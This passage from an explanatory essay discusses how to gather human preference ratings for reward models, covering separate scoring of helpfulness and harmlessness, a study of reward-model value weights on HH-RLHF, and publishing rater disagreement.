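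For difficult tasks, Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, clear instructions, and short tasks or small chunks to limit fatigue. Splitting a task is a problem if it separates things that raters need to weigh together. A rater who sees only the paragraph with the instructions might choose differently from one who also sees the warning below it.

Scoring each value separately is a natural way to handle value conflict. In the jailbreak experiment, the reward model trained on helpfulness behaved very differently from the one trained on harmlessness, and this difference was not visible in the model trained on both. A developer with two scores can choose how to combine them and change that choice later without collecting new ratings. This is possible only if someone recorded which value each rater was judging.

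Researchers can also estimate how much a trained reward model favours each value. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features and compared these labels with a reward model's scores. After training on the data, the reward model gave harmless text 2.09 points more than harmful text with otherwise similar features, whereas an earlier version had given it 0.85 points less. The trained model still scored the answer people had rejected above the one they had chosen in 26% of the 160,800 pairs.

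Ambiguous pairs seem to explain part of this. When the reward model matched the human choice both before and after this training, the language model agreed with the human choice in 86% of pairs. When the reward model contradicted the human choice both times, the language model agreed with it in only 34%. Revel and colleagues attribute some of the failures to noise in the data. The human labels in those pairs may be slips, or people may have weighed helpfulness against harm differently from both models. An average of 2.09 points for harmlessness doesn't show which explanation is right.

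An explicit priority rule is simpler and makes raters more consistent, but consistency can be misleading. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers defined television violence so precisely that their raters agreed closely, but the resulting categories grouped *America's Funniest Home Videos* with *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime series. A rule that safety always comes first could produce similarly consistent data while requiring raters to reject harmless answers they would otherwise defend.

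When reasonable people still disagree, the developer can record the disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends publishing each rater's choices instead of a single combined label, and compares this with courts, which issue one binding decision but also publish dissenting opinions. The chatbot must still give the user some answer about the medicine, but the record lets the developer see who would have answered differently and revisit the decision if the rule works badly.
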